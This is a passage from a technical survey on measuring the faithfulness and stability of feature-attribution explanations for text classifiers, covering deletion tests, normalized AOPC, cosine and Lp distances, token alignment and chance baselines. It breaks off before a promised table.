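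Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. A classifier learns from whole texts, so its response to a text with parts removed is hard to predict. When the score falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost evidence, the unfamiliar form of the remaining text, or both. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) summarizes an argument by Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) that the model's prior tendencies shape the attributions for such texts, rather than the learned features that drive its predictions.

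Crothers and colleagues looked for the problem in the internal representations of BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. They averaged the representations of all the texts in a dataset to find its centre, then masked more and more tokens in each text. On all four datasets, the masked texts drifted away from the centre. They infer that this drift is a likely cause of erratic predictions. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, since removing an important word should change a text's representation even when the model is working properly.

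Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured strangeness more directly, by how improbable a text is according to the model. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of a sample of original sentences. Their model was Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter language model, which they used in two forms: one fine-tuned on the classification task and one that had only general training in following instructions. For the general version on SST-2, these percentages of the altered texts were out of distribution:

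| Operator | Words chosen by gradient norm | Words chosen by leave-one-out | Words chosen by Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Attention to the word switched off | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |

The deletion row shows that the problem does not necessarily cancel out when an evaluator compares attribution methods on one model. Deleting the words chosen by Kernel SHAP produced strange texts four times as often as deleting those chosen by gradient norm. A method could therefore get a better deletion score partly because deleting its chosen words breaks more sentences.

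For the fine-tuned version, no operator put more than 2.3 per cent of the texts out of distribution, and the attribution methods ranked similarly under all of them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models withstand altered input. The similar rankings are good news for anyone evaluating a fine-tuned classifier. The low percentages are harder to interpret because, as the two also note, fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd text, so the percentages may be low even when the texts are odd.

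### Attempts to keep the text natural

One remedy is to replace words with plausible ones, as Marg does. Mariotti and colleagues point out that the language models supplying the replacements rely on most of the text being intact, so evaluators resample at most 20 per cent of the tokens. Evaluators therefore cannot measure the end of the deletion curve.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask the 10 per cent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, then use a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that the prediction changes to the runner-up class. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 per cent, up to a limit of 50 per cent. An attribution method does well if few tokens have to be changed. With an editor built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, at most 1.7 per cent of the texts in the comparison above were out of distribution.

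On SST-2 with the fine-tuned classifier, this editor had to change an average of 33.5 per cent of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient norm and 35.5 per cent when they were chosen by leave-one-out. The figures for Kernel SHAP (44.1) and Integrated Gradients (45.7) were about the same as for a random choice (44.6), which is surprising because both methods have done well elsewhere. The set-up may explain the Integrated Gradients result, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps between the baseline and the text, while Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended at least 20.

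The editor also changes what the test measures, because it can add evidence for the other class, whereas deletion takes evidence away. In the four-word sentiment model, "film" contributes nothing, but replacing it with a word of weight −4 would lower the logit from 3.0 to −1.0 and flip the prediction, making the position of "film" look important. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

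Another approach is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. If the evaluator does this only for the evaluation, the resulting curve describes a different classifier from the one in use. Including masked texts in the original training avoids this problem. The company Guide Labs trained its language model Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked. It argues from this training design that the model learned a representation of "no information at this position", so masked input is in distribution by construction (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). The argument applies only to the mask token, so an evaluator who deletes words instead loses the benefit. Random masking also rarely hides only the most informative words of a text, as a deletion test does at every step.

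### Why scores from two classifiers don't compare

Crothers and colleagues show why deletion tests cannot be used to argue that one classifier is more interpretable than another, as researchers have done. They masked tokens in order of attribution until the predicted class changed, and defined fidelity as one minus the average share of tokens they had to mask. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa classified almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their fidelity scores were 30.4% and 11.8%.

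The gap comes mostly from texts whose predicted class never changed, however many tokens Crothers and colleagues masked. These made up 9 per cent of the texts for BERT and 86 per cent for RoBERTa. About 91 per cent of the comments in the dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment hardly ever makes it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged predictions were presumably correct, but they made its explanations score worse.

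Edin and colleagues found a second reason, which applies even when an explanation is exactly right. For example, suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four features, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1.0, and in both the weights are the true attributions. Removing the features one by one, largest weight first, reduces the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it concentrates its weight on fewer features.

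Interactions between features also shift the range of possible scores. In another example, no ordering of the four features can average above 0.6 for a model that needs only one feature of each pair, or below 0.65 for a model that needs both. The worst possible explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

To correct for this, Edin and colleagues search for the orderings with the lowest and highest AOPC for each model and text, and rescale:

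normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

Both additive models now score 1. In tests on short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues then compared the raw and normalized rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. For rankings of attribution methods within one model, the correlations on longer texts were between 0.81 and 0.99. For rankings of models, they ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. Normalization therefore matters little when comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients on a single classifier, but it can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading conferences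 that compared classifiers using raw scores.

A normalized score still needs a random baseline, because zero stands for the worst possible order, which is much worse than chance. For "warm funny moving film", the average drop over k = 1 to 4 ranges from 0.233 to 0.541, and a random order gets a normalized score of 0.45. An explainer that scores 0.45 on this text is therefore no better than guessing, though the score could be misread as "nearly half as faithful as possible". The constant explainer that always ranks the last word highest gets 0.44 if the software breaks ties from left to right.

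The rescaling also does not solve the out-of-distribution problem, because the search for the two limits uses masked texts too. After normalization, the best attribution method on longer Yelp reviews scored 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that the way RoBERTa processes text fits the assumptions of current attribution methods poorly, but an unusual reaction to mask tokens could produce the same gap.

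The approximate search takes a moderate amount of computing time for most texts. On one data-centre GPU, it took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for 512 tokens. A dataset of news articles needed a search 200 times as wide before the limits became stable.

### When the criteria reverse each other

The result can depend on the faithfulness criterion even when the classifier and operator stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can do this, as described earlier, and the researchers prove that infidelity can also rank explanations in the opposite order from either one.

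The four-word model is enough to show how infidelity can part from the other two. One explanation doubles every entry of the exact vector A, giving (4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.0). Its order is right and its sizes are wrong. Another is (1.7, 1.8, 0.5, 0.0), where the sizes are nearly right but "funny" comes ahead of "warm". At k = 1, using deletion:

| Criterion | Doubled scores | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
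| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | **0.222** | 0.135 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | **0.222** | 0.330 |
| Infidelity on the logit (lower is better) | 1.625 | **0.045** |

The first explanation is better for identifying which word mattered most, and the second is better for predicting how much removing a given word will lower the logit.

A single case is enough to prove the theorem, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice. Delaunay's results contain a mild example. On e-SNLI with deletion, logit-based Kernel SHAP scores better than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness (0.664 to 0.591) but worse on sufficiency (0.287 to 0.277, where lower is better). The sufficiency difference of 0.01 over 100 texts could easily be noise. LIME also scores worse than leave-one-out on sufficiency, although Delaunay writes that the coalition methods consistently did better.

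Shanklin and colleagues don't regard such disagreements as measurement errors that a better metric would remove. An attribution vector can be read as a ranking, a set of important words or a forecast of how the score will change, and each reading needs a different test. They conclude that anyone who uses a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

Their case study concerns American lenders, who must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by replacing an applicant's details with those of an approved reference applicant, which is in effect a removal operator. Their example used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short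 of qualifying.

The purpose doesn't settle everything, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of the listed ones. Shanklin and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method but don't offer a replacement rule, because judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty.

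The same reasoning can settle some choices for text classifiers. If a website tells users which words to take out of a rejected post, deletion is the right operator, because users will delete those words. The choice is less clear when a developer only wants to know what the model "used". Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the reference for an absent feature is part of what is being measured or just a way of measuring it.

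### Tests with a built-in answer

An evaluator can avoid removing words by building texts in which the location of the evidence is known. Human annotators can't reliably identify that evidence, because a model may not use what people would use. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer for 64.0 per cent of the samples. A faithful explanation of those answers might well leave out the question, and human annotators would mark that explanation wrong.

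TextFocus, the test by Mariotti and colleagues, relies on the dataset's labels instead. It joins several sentences into a "mosaic", half of them from a target class and half from other classes, in random order. Positive attributions should fall on the target sentences and negative ones on the rest. After dividing each sentence's attributions by its length, the score is

TextFocus = correctly placed attribution / all attribution

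where both totals ignore the sign. Mariotti and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three classification tasks and found Integrated Gradients the best overall. They increased the number of steps until the attributions added up to within 1 per cent of the correct total, which may help to explain why the method did so much better here than in the test by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh.

The built-in answer applies only to whole sentences and can be wrong about individual words. For example, we can join "warm funny film" to "slow moving film", using the same bag-of-words weights as before and −1.8 for "slow". The model classifies both sentences correctly, but it gives "moving" a positive weight. The exact attribution vector therefore has a positive score in the negative sentence, and its TextFocus score is 0.91. An explanation that wrongly gave "moving" a zero would get 1.0.

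Mosaics are also unusual inputs for a classifier trained on single sentences, so the test still has the out-of-distribution problem. Mariotti and colleagues use only sentences that the model classifies correctly, to be more confident that it has found real evidence. The score therefore provides little information about explanations of errors, which are often the ones a developer needs.

Delaunay instructed the model to rate a routine medical note as urgent whenever it contained a medically irrelevant code word, such as "velvet". If the model follows the rule, the code word must be the cause of the urgent rating. But the smallest model followed only 33.7 per cent of these rules, and where it didn't, there was no known cause to compare with.

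The triage notes also had planted answers, which were sentences describing warning signs such as very low blood pressure. Among correctly classified notes, about 55 per cent of leave-one-out's top words fell inside these sentences, compared with about 48 per cent for Kernel SHAP and 33 per cent for a random ranking. Leave-one-out scored highest on this test, although it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods on the same task. Delaunay suggests that Shapley values spread the credit over more of the surrounding words. The model may also have relied on some of those words, in which case Kernel SHAP lost points for correctly identifying them.

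## Computing cosine similarity and Lp distances on text explanations

Cosine similarity and Lp distances compare two attribution vectors instead of testing one against the classifier. The arithmetic is simple, but with text it is harder to decide which entries of the two vectors correspond.

### The four formulas

Let A = (a₁, …, aₙ) and B = (b₁, …, bₙ), where entry i refers to the same word in both. The norm ‖A‖ = √(Σ aᵢ²) is the Euclidean length of the vector. Then

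cosine(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

L1 = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

L2 = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

L∞ = the largest |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The exact vector for "warm funny moving film" is A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0). If another method explains the same prediction with B = (1.4, 1.7, 0.5, 0.2), the scores differ by 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so L1 is 1.0, L2 is √0.44 = 0.663 and L∞ is 0.6. The dot product is 5.60 and the norms are 2.550 and 2.267, so the cosine similarity is 0.969.

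These are the results for B and for three multiples of A:

| Compared with A | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 0.663 | 0.6 | 0.969 |
| 0.75 × A | 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 × A | 4.0 | 2.550 | 2.0 | 1 |
| −1 × A | 8.0 | 5.099 | 4.0 | −1 |

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a distance of 0 means that they are identical. A cosine of −1 means that they point in opposite directions, so each word has the same relative weight in both, but with the opposite sign. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes −1 as "completely dissimilar vectors", which is misleading because vectors that share no words with non-zero scores have a cosine of 0. If a method produces only non-negative scores, the cosine can't go below 0.

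### What each measure leaves out

Multiplying B by a positive number c doesn't change the cosine, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula by c. It does change Lp distances, since the distance between A and cA is |1 − c| times the Lp norm of A. This matters whenever two explanations use different scales. For the four-word text, gradient × input returns A when it explains the logit and about 0.045 × A when it explains the probability. The cosine between the two vectors is 1, but their L1 distance is 3.82.

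Ignoring scale can also be a disadvantage. If every Integrated Gradients score halves after an edit, the difference between the model's output on the text and on the baseline has also halved, but the cosine between the two explanations is still 1. Reporting the ratio of the norms, ‖B‖/‖A‖ (0.889 here), alongside the cosine helps reveal such changes.

However, an Lp distance alone can't distinguish a change of scale from a change in which words matter. In the table, B and 0.75 × A are equally far from A in L1, but only B moves weight between words. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show the same thing with images. They altered one picture in three ways so that each new attribution vector was an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original. The pixel rankings agreed with the original ranking to very different degrees, and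 cosine similarity reflected those differences. They also prove that a higher cosine goes with a higher expected rank correlation, but the proof assumes non-negative scores and only certain kinds of change between the vectors.

Swapping the first and last entries in both A and B gives "film" the high scores that belonged to "warm", but every result in the first row of the table stays the same because none of the four formulas contains the classifier.

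### Normalising, centring and dividing by zero

Expanding the square in the L2 formula shows how it relates to the cosine:

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ × cosine(A, B)

If we first divide each vector by its own norm, both norms become 1 and the equation reduces to

‖A − B‖² = 2 − 2 × cosine(A, B)

In the example, the squared L2 distance between the normalised vectors is 2 − 2 × 0.969 = 0.062, so the L2 distance is 0.25. The L2 distance between unit-length vectors always falls as their cosine similarity rises, so both measures rank pairs in the same order from most to least similar, and reporting both is redundant. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, or by the largest absolute score, also removes the scale, but the equation no longer holds.

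Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine gives the Pearson correlation. A has a mean of 1.0 and becomes (1.0, 0.5, −0.5, −1.0), and B has a mean of 0.95 and becomes (0.45, 0.75, −0.45, −0.75). Their cosine is 0.920. Rescaling a vector or adding a constant to all its scores therefore does not change the Pearson correlation.

Some of the main work on attacking text explanations uses this version. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) define the distance between two attribution vectors as 1 − (r + 1)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.040 for A and B. One minus the cosine would be 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 2, so comparing distances from different papers is unsafe without checking the formulas.

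Centring can make the comparison unstable when the scores barely vary. Wang and Kong warn that a tiny change can then move the Pearson correlation between −1 and 1. For example, (1.01, 1, 1, 1) and (0.99, 1, 1, 1) differ by only 0.02 in one entry. Their cosine similarity is above 0.9999, but their Pearson correlation is −1. If all the scores in a vector are equal, the correlation is undefined.

The cosine is undefined when either vector contains only zeros, because that vector's norm is zero. Gradients can all be zero where the function is flat, and LIME can produce a zero vector when a penalty shrinks every coefficient to zero. Software may return an error, a missing value or a zero, and averaging these zeros with real cosine values makes the method look less stable than it is. The cosine can also be misleading when both vectors are close to zero. The cosine between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01)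 is 0, the same as for two large vectors with no words in common, although their L1 distance is only 0.02. Distance is a better measure for such pairs.

### How text length affects the distances

Suppose that each of n words changes its score by the same amount d. Adding up n equal changes gives an L1 distance of nd. The L2 distance is √(n × d²), or d√n, and L∞ is d. With d = 0.1:

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
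|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 words of a 4-word text | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All 400 words of a 400-word text | 40 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 word of a 400-word text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When texts vary in length, the average L1 distance mostly reflects the long ones. Dividing L1 by n, or L2 by √n, gives the typical change per word, which is 0.1 in both of the first two rows. But it also reduces the L1 distance in the third row to 0.00025, which makes the change easy to miss.

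Real scores change in size as texts grow, which complicates the correction. When Integrated Gradients explains a probability, its scores add up to at most 1 regardless of the number of words, so individual scores and the L∞ distance tend to be smaller in long texts. Cosine similarity doesn't automatically grow with length. For example, joining each vector to a copy of itself doubles the L1 distance between them but leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. The cosine similarity expected by chance does depend on length, however.

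### What L∞ reports

Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, measured how Integrated Gradients explanations of film-review sentences changed when they altered the text. They used the cosine to measure the overall shift, and L∞ because it "focuses on the most important word". L∞ is actually the largest change in any word's score, though it is commonly read the way they describe. If an edit turns A into (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.9), L∞ is 0.9 because of the change in "film", while the most important word, "warm", keeps its score of 2.0.

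The word with the highest score is often also the word whose score changes most, which may explain the misreading. When an edit multiplies every score by the same factor, the highest absolute score changes most. In their misspelling test, Atmakuri and colleagues altered the word with the highest score, so a large change in that word's score is likely. In their deletion test, they removed the words with the lowest scores, so there is much less reason to expect the highest score to change most. Anyone interested in the most important word can report its score before and after the edit. With L∞, it helps to name the word that produced the value.

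### From subwords to words

Cosine similarity and Lp distances compare vectors entry by entry, so entry i must refer to the same word in both. Tokenizers can break this alignment even when no word is inserted or deleted. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which a language model may receive either as one token or as "ta" and "ble". A misspelling can cause such a split in a word that is normally a single token, which adds an entry to the new vector and shifts every later entry by one.

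Combining token scores into word scores restores the match, but there is more than one way to do it. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of a word's tokens, which preserves their total. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the scores, for example over the three tokens of "ailments". The two methods can give different vectors. Suppose the tokens "heart", "warming", "funny" and "film" have scores of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.0. For "heartwarming funny film", summing gives (1.8, 1.2, 0.0) and averaging gives (0.9, 1.2, 0.0). The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.943, but the highest-scored word is "heartwarming" with summing and "funny" with averaging.

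*DocXEval* (2026), a test of explanations for models that read documents as text and images, uses a third rule. It adds up the scores in each group, then scales down the totals of larger groups so that size doesn't inflate their importance. When the smallest group is a single token, this amounts to averaging. The adjustment makes sense for unsigned scores such as gradient norms, because each extra piece adds a positive amount. It is less necessary for methods whose scores add up to the model's output, because splitting a word tends to divide its credit among the pieces. *DePass* (2025), a method of this kind, notes that scores may spread across subwords.

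With additive scores, averaging can make an explanation look unstable when only the spelling has changed. Suppose a neural classifier assigns the scores in A, and a misspelling splits "funny" into two tokens with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Summing them still gives 1.5, so the vectors are identical. Averaging them gives 0.75, which lowers the cosine to 0.961 and produces an L1 distance of 0.75. Atmakuri and colleagues averaged token scores to get word scores for their deletion test. If they did the same with misspellings, some of the change they measured may come from the averaging.

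Perturbation methods such as LIME can avoid the problem by removing whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that word scores were much more reliable when the methods altered whole words than when they added up the scores of finer features. The experiments used audio, so this is encouraging but indirect evidence for text.

### Matching words after an edit

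Shifting the words by one position is enough to make a comparison misleading. Suppose "this", with a weight of zero, is added to the front of the example text. The exact vector for "this warm funny moving film" is (0.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0), and every original word keeps its score. If a program adds a zero to the end of A to make the lengths equal, it compares (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0) with the new vector position by position. The cosine is 3.75/6.5 = 0.577 and the L1 distance is 4.0, the same distance as if every score had doubled. Matching the words first gives a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0.

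After a deletion, the evaluator also needs a rule for the missing word. Deleting "funny" leaves "warm moving film", with an exact vector of (2.0, 0.5, 0.0). Three rules give three results:

| Rule | Original | Edited | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "funny" out of both | (2.0, 0.5, 0.0) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 1 |
| Score the missing "funny" as 0 | (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | (2.0, 0.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 0.809 |
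| Compare by position, add 0 at the end | (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | (2.0, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0) | 0.904 |

The first rule measures whether the scores of the remaining words changed, which is usually the purpose of a stability test. The second also counts the deletion itself as a change in the explanation. The third compares "funny" with "moving", so its result is meaningless, although it looks unremarkable and lies between the other two. Atmakuri and colleagues do not say which rule they used for their deletion test.

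Ivankay and colleagues avoid the issue by forbidding insertions and deletions, which change the length of the input. Substitutions still require deciding whether the old and new words share an entry, because the replaced word no longer exists in the new text. Suppose "tender" replaces "warm" and also scores 2.0. The cosine is 1 if the two words share an entry, and 2.5/6.5 = 0.385 if they are treated as unrelated words, each with a score of zero in the text where it doesn't occur.

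Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, use the first option in their comparison, recording which word replaced which. They call this simple when both lists are equally long and the edits replace single words. When an explanation lists only its top words, a word may have no partner, and they apply a penalty. Giving the missing word a score of zero would be a guess, because a word just below the cut-off can score well above zero. They also give partial credit for close synonyms, a refinement that belongs with the attacks it was designed for.

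Repeated words also cause a mismatch. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together and returns one score per distinct word, whereas gradient methods return one score per position. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, show an edit that changes "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contains "thinking". The new text has one fewer distinct word, so the LIME explanation loses an entry, and its score for "thinking" now covers two positions. Burger, Chen and Le list as a weakness of Lp distances that they cannot handle lists of unequal length.

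One word can also be matched to several. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared explanations of English texts with explanations of their translations. They used an automatic word aligner and added up the scores of all the words matched to each English word, so the score for "8pm" is compared with the combined score for "20" and "Uhr" in German. The same procedure would work for a paraphrase, but any alignment error would count as instability.

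### Special tokens, padding and unrelated texts

Models such as BERT add markers at the start and end of a text, and these receive attribution scores too. If a marker has a large score in both vectors, their cosine similarity can be high even when they disagree about the words. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a start marker that scores 3 in both raises it to 0.9 but leaves the Lp distances unchanged.

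Padding tokens lengthen short texts so that the model can process several texts together. If their scores are zero, they don't affect the cosine or the distances, but they do change any average per entry. They also change Pearson correlation, because they pull the means towards zero. Four padding zeros raise the correlation between A and B from 0.920 to 0.955. It is best to remove both kinds of token before comparing explanations.

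Padding also makes it possible to compare vectors that have no entries in common. Sakib and colleagues averaged the cosine between SHAP vectors of different reviews with the same label, and took a low average to mean that the model's explanations were inconsistent. They describe padding the inputs but do not describe matching words across reviews. Their averages ranged from about 0.005 to 0.22 across three models and two datasets. A perfectly consistent explainer could get equally low values. If entries are ordered by position, "warm film" and "film warm" have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a cosine of 0, although the bag-of-words model treats "warm" identically in both. Giving each word in the vocabulary its own entry would correct this case, but two reviews with few words in common would still have a cosine near 0.

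### Conventions to declare

Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating explanations, so a cosine or distance means little without the settings behind it. For normalisation, a report should give:

- the output explained, as a logit or a probability
- the unit of each entry, the rule for combining subwords and the rule for unmatched words
- the norm used for scaling, if any, and whether the scaling came before or after the removal of special tokens
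- any centring or division by text length
- the treatment of vectors that contain only zeros.

The distance between two explanations depends on whether the marker is removed before or after scaling. For example, two explanations might have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a shared marker score of 3. Their L2 distance is 1.414 if the marker is removed before scaling to unit length, and 0.447 if it is removed after. *DePass* reports raw and normalised scores side by side, so readers can apply whichever convention they need.

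The sign convention needs its own statement, starting with which class a positive score supports. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) counts a positive score as evidence for the predicted label. In a two-class model with a single logit, explaining the other class reverses every sign. A program that explains the positive class in one run and the negative class in the next will therefore report a cosine similarity of −1 for an unchanged explanation.

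Readers also need to know whether the scores are signed. In their experiments on fooling explanations, Ivankay and colleagues add up the absolute derivatives for the gradient method but keep the signs for Integrated Gradients, so the same correlation means something different for each method. Suppose the scores for "warm slow" change from (2.0, −1.8) to (2.0, 1.8), which turns "slow" from evidence against the class into evidence for it. The cosine similarity between the two explanations is 0.105 with signs and 1 without them.

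Zaman and Belinkov measured the effect of this choice. For gradient × input, the rank correlation between the English and translated explanations was 0.06 when they averaged the signed scores of each word's embedding dimensions, and 0.72 when they took the L2 norm, which removes the signs. For Integrated Gradients, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.61. They conclude that the norm gives more faithful explanations. However, agreement between two vectors is evidence only of stability rather than faithfulness, and some of the gain may come from discarding signs on which the explanations disagreed.

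## Deciding how large a difference is meaningful

A cosine similarity of 0.7 between two attribution vectors can mean that they agree well or no better than random numbers would. An L2 distance of 1.8 is just as hard to interpret by itself. To judge either number, an evaluator needs to know how far apart unrelated explanations are, and how much explanations of the same text differ when nothing important has changed.

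### Chance agreement

Suppose that two vectors contain pure noise, with n independent entries drawn from a distribution with mean m and mean square s. Because the entries are independent, the product aᵢbᵢ averages m², so the dot product is about nm². Each norm is about √(ns), so the norms multiply to about ns. For long vectors, the cosine is therefore close to

nm² / (ns) = m² / s

which is the squared mean divided by the mean square.

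| Random entries | Mean | Mean square | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute values of the same noise | 0.798 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.75 |

Taking absolute values raises the expected cosine similarity of two random vectors from 0 to 0.64. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence that two long vectors of signed scores agree, but almost no evidence of agreement if the scores are unsigned. Using the L2 norms of gradients as scores can raise the chance similarity further. If each word's gradient had 768 independent Gaussian components, every word would have nearly the same norm, and the chance cosine would exceed 0.999. The norms of real gradients vary much more, but they still need a separate baseline.

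How large a cosine similarity is meaningful also depends on text length. If two explanations assign each word a score of signed Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of their cosine is 1/√n, where n is the number of words. About 9 per cent of such random pairs exceed 0.7 on a four-word text, but only about one in 5,000 do on a twenty-word text.

Real scores rarely follow such a tidy distribution, so shuffling them is safer. Take the earlier pair A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) and B = (1.4, 1.7, 0.5, 0.2), whose cosine is 0.969. Assigning B's scores to the words in all 24 possible orders gives an average cosine of 0.66. Three of the orders reach 0.969 or more, so a cosine this high would come up by chance one time in eight. The same shuffles give a root-mean-square L2 distance of 2.01, so a distance of 1.8 would be little better than chance here. The same distance would be enormous for the gradient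 × input scores of the probability, where the whole vector has a length of only 0.115.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used random models as a baseline, for tabular data, in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. For L2, they randomly divide a fixed total of 0.4 among the features and calculate the typical distance between two such vectors. For rankings, they randomly disturb a shared order. They report the percentage of pairs of runs that lie further apart than the baseline. They found that L2 distances could suggest stability even when the top-ranked feature changed. However, the L2 baseline depends on how concentrated the evaluator makes the random vectors. Hwang and colleagues also warn that exceeding a baseline does not establish statistical significance.

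### Repeated runs on the same text

Two explanations of the same prediction by the same method can easily be more similar than chance, so for a sampling method it is more useful to compare against a second run on the unchanged text. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) compared repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on fine-tuned BERT models. They used five random seeds to explain 500 Yelp reviews and 500 texts from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

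| Samples per explanation | Rank correlation, Yelp | Shared tokens in the top five, Yelp | Seconds per text, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 |

At 200 samples, two runs on a Yelp review share about one of their top five tokens. If an evaluator edited the reviews and found a rank correlation of 0.16, the edit might have had no effect. Runs agree even less on longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a short phrase can decide the label, and a random sample is less likely to include any given phrase as the text grows.

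They also measured the mean squared error between runs, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of tokens. On Yelp, it rounded to 0.00 at 25 samples and rose to 0.82 at 200, even though the rankings became more stable. When all the scores are tiny, so are their differences, even if the rankings are unrelated. Yang's (2026) dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reprints this study as a chapter, so it adds no independent confirmation.

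LIME varies less, at least with thousands of samples. Burger and colleagues (2023) explained unchanged texts with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82.0 per cent for tweets, 84.0 per cent for descriptions of symptoms and 71.5 per cent for film reviews. A similarity of 72 per cent after someone edits a film review therefore doesn't indicate a problem. These figures combine random variation with the effect of changing the number of samples. Rerunning LIME at 5,000 samples with new seeds would give a baseline for random variation alone, and the similarities would probably be higher.

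### Retrained classifiers

Gradient methods return the same vector on every run, so repeating them provides no baseline. Retraining the classifier with a different random seed does provide one, because it usually produces a slightly different model.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the random starting values of the layers above a pretrained encoder. They used four datasets and four encoders, which made 16 pairs. For texts on which both models made the same prediction, they took the top 25 per cent of tokens from each explanation and divided the number of shared tokens by the number in either set. As a control, they repeated this with an untrained model, which had the pretrained encoder but random layers on top. The averages were as follows, in per cent:

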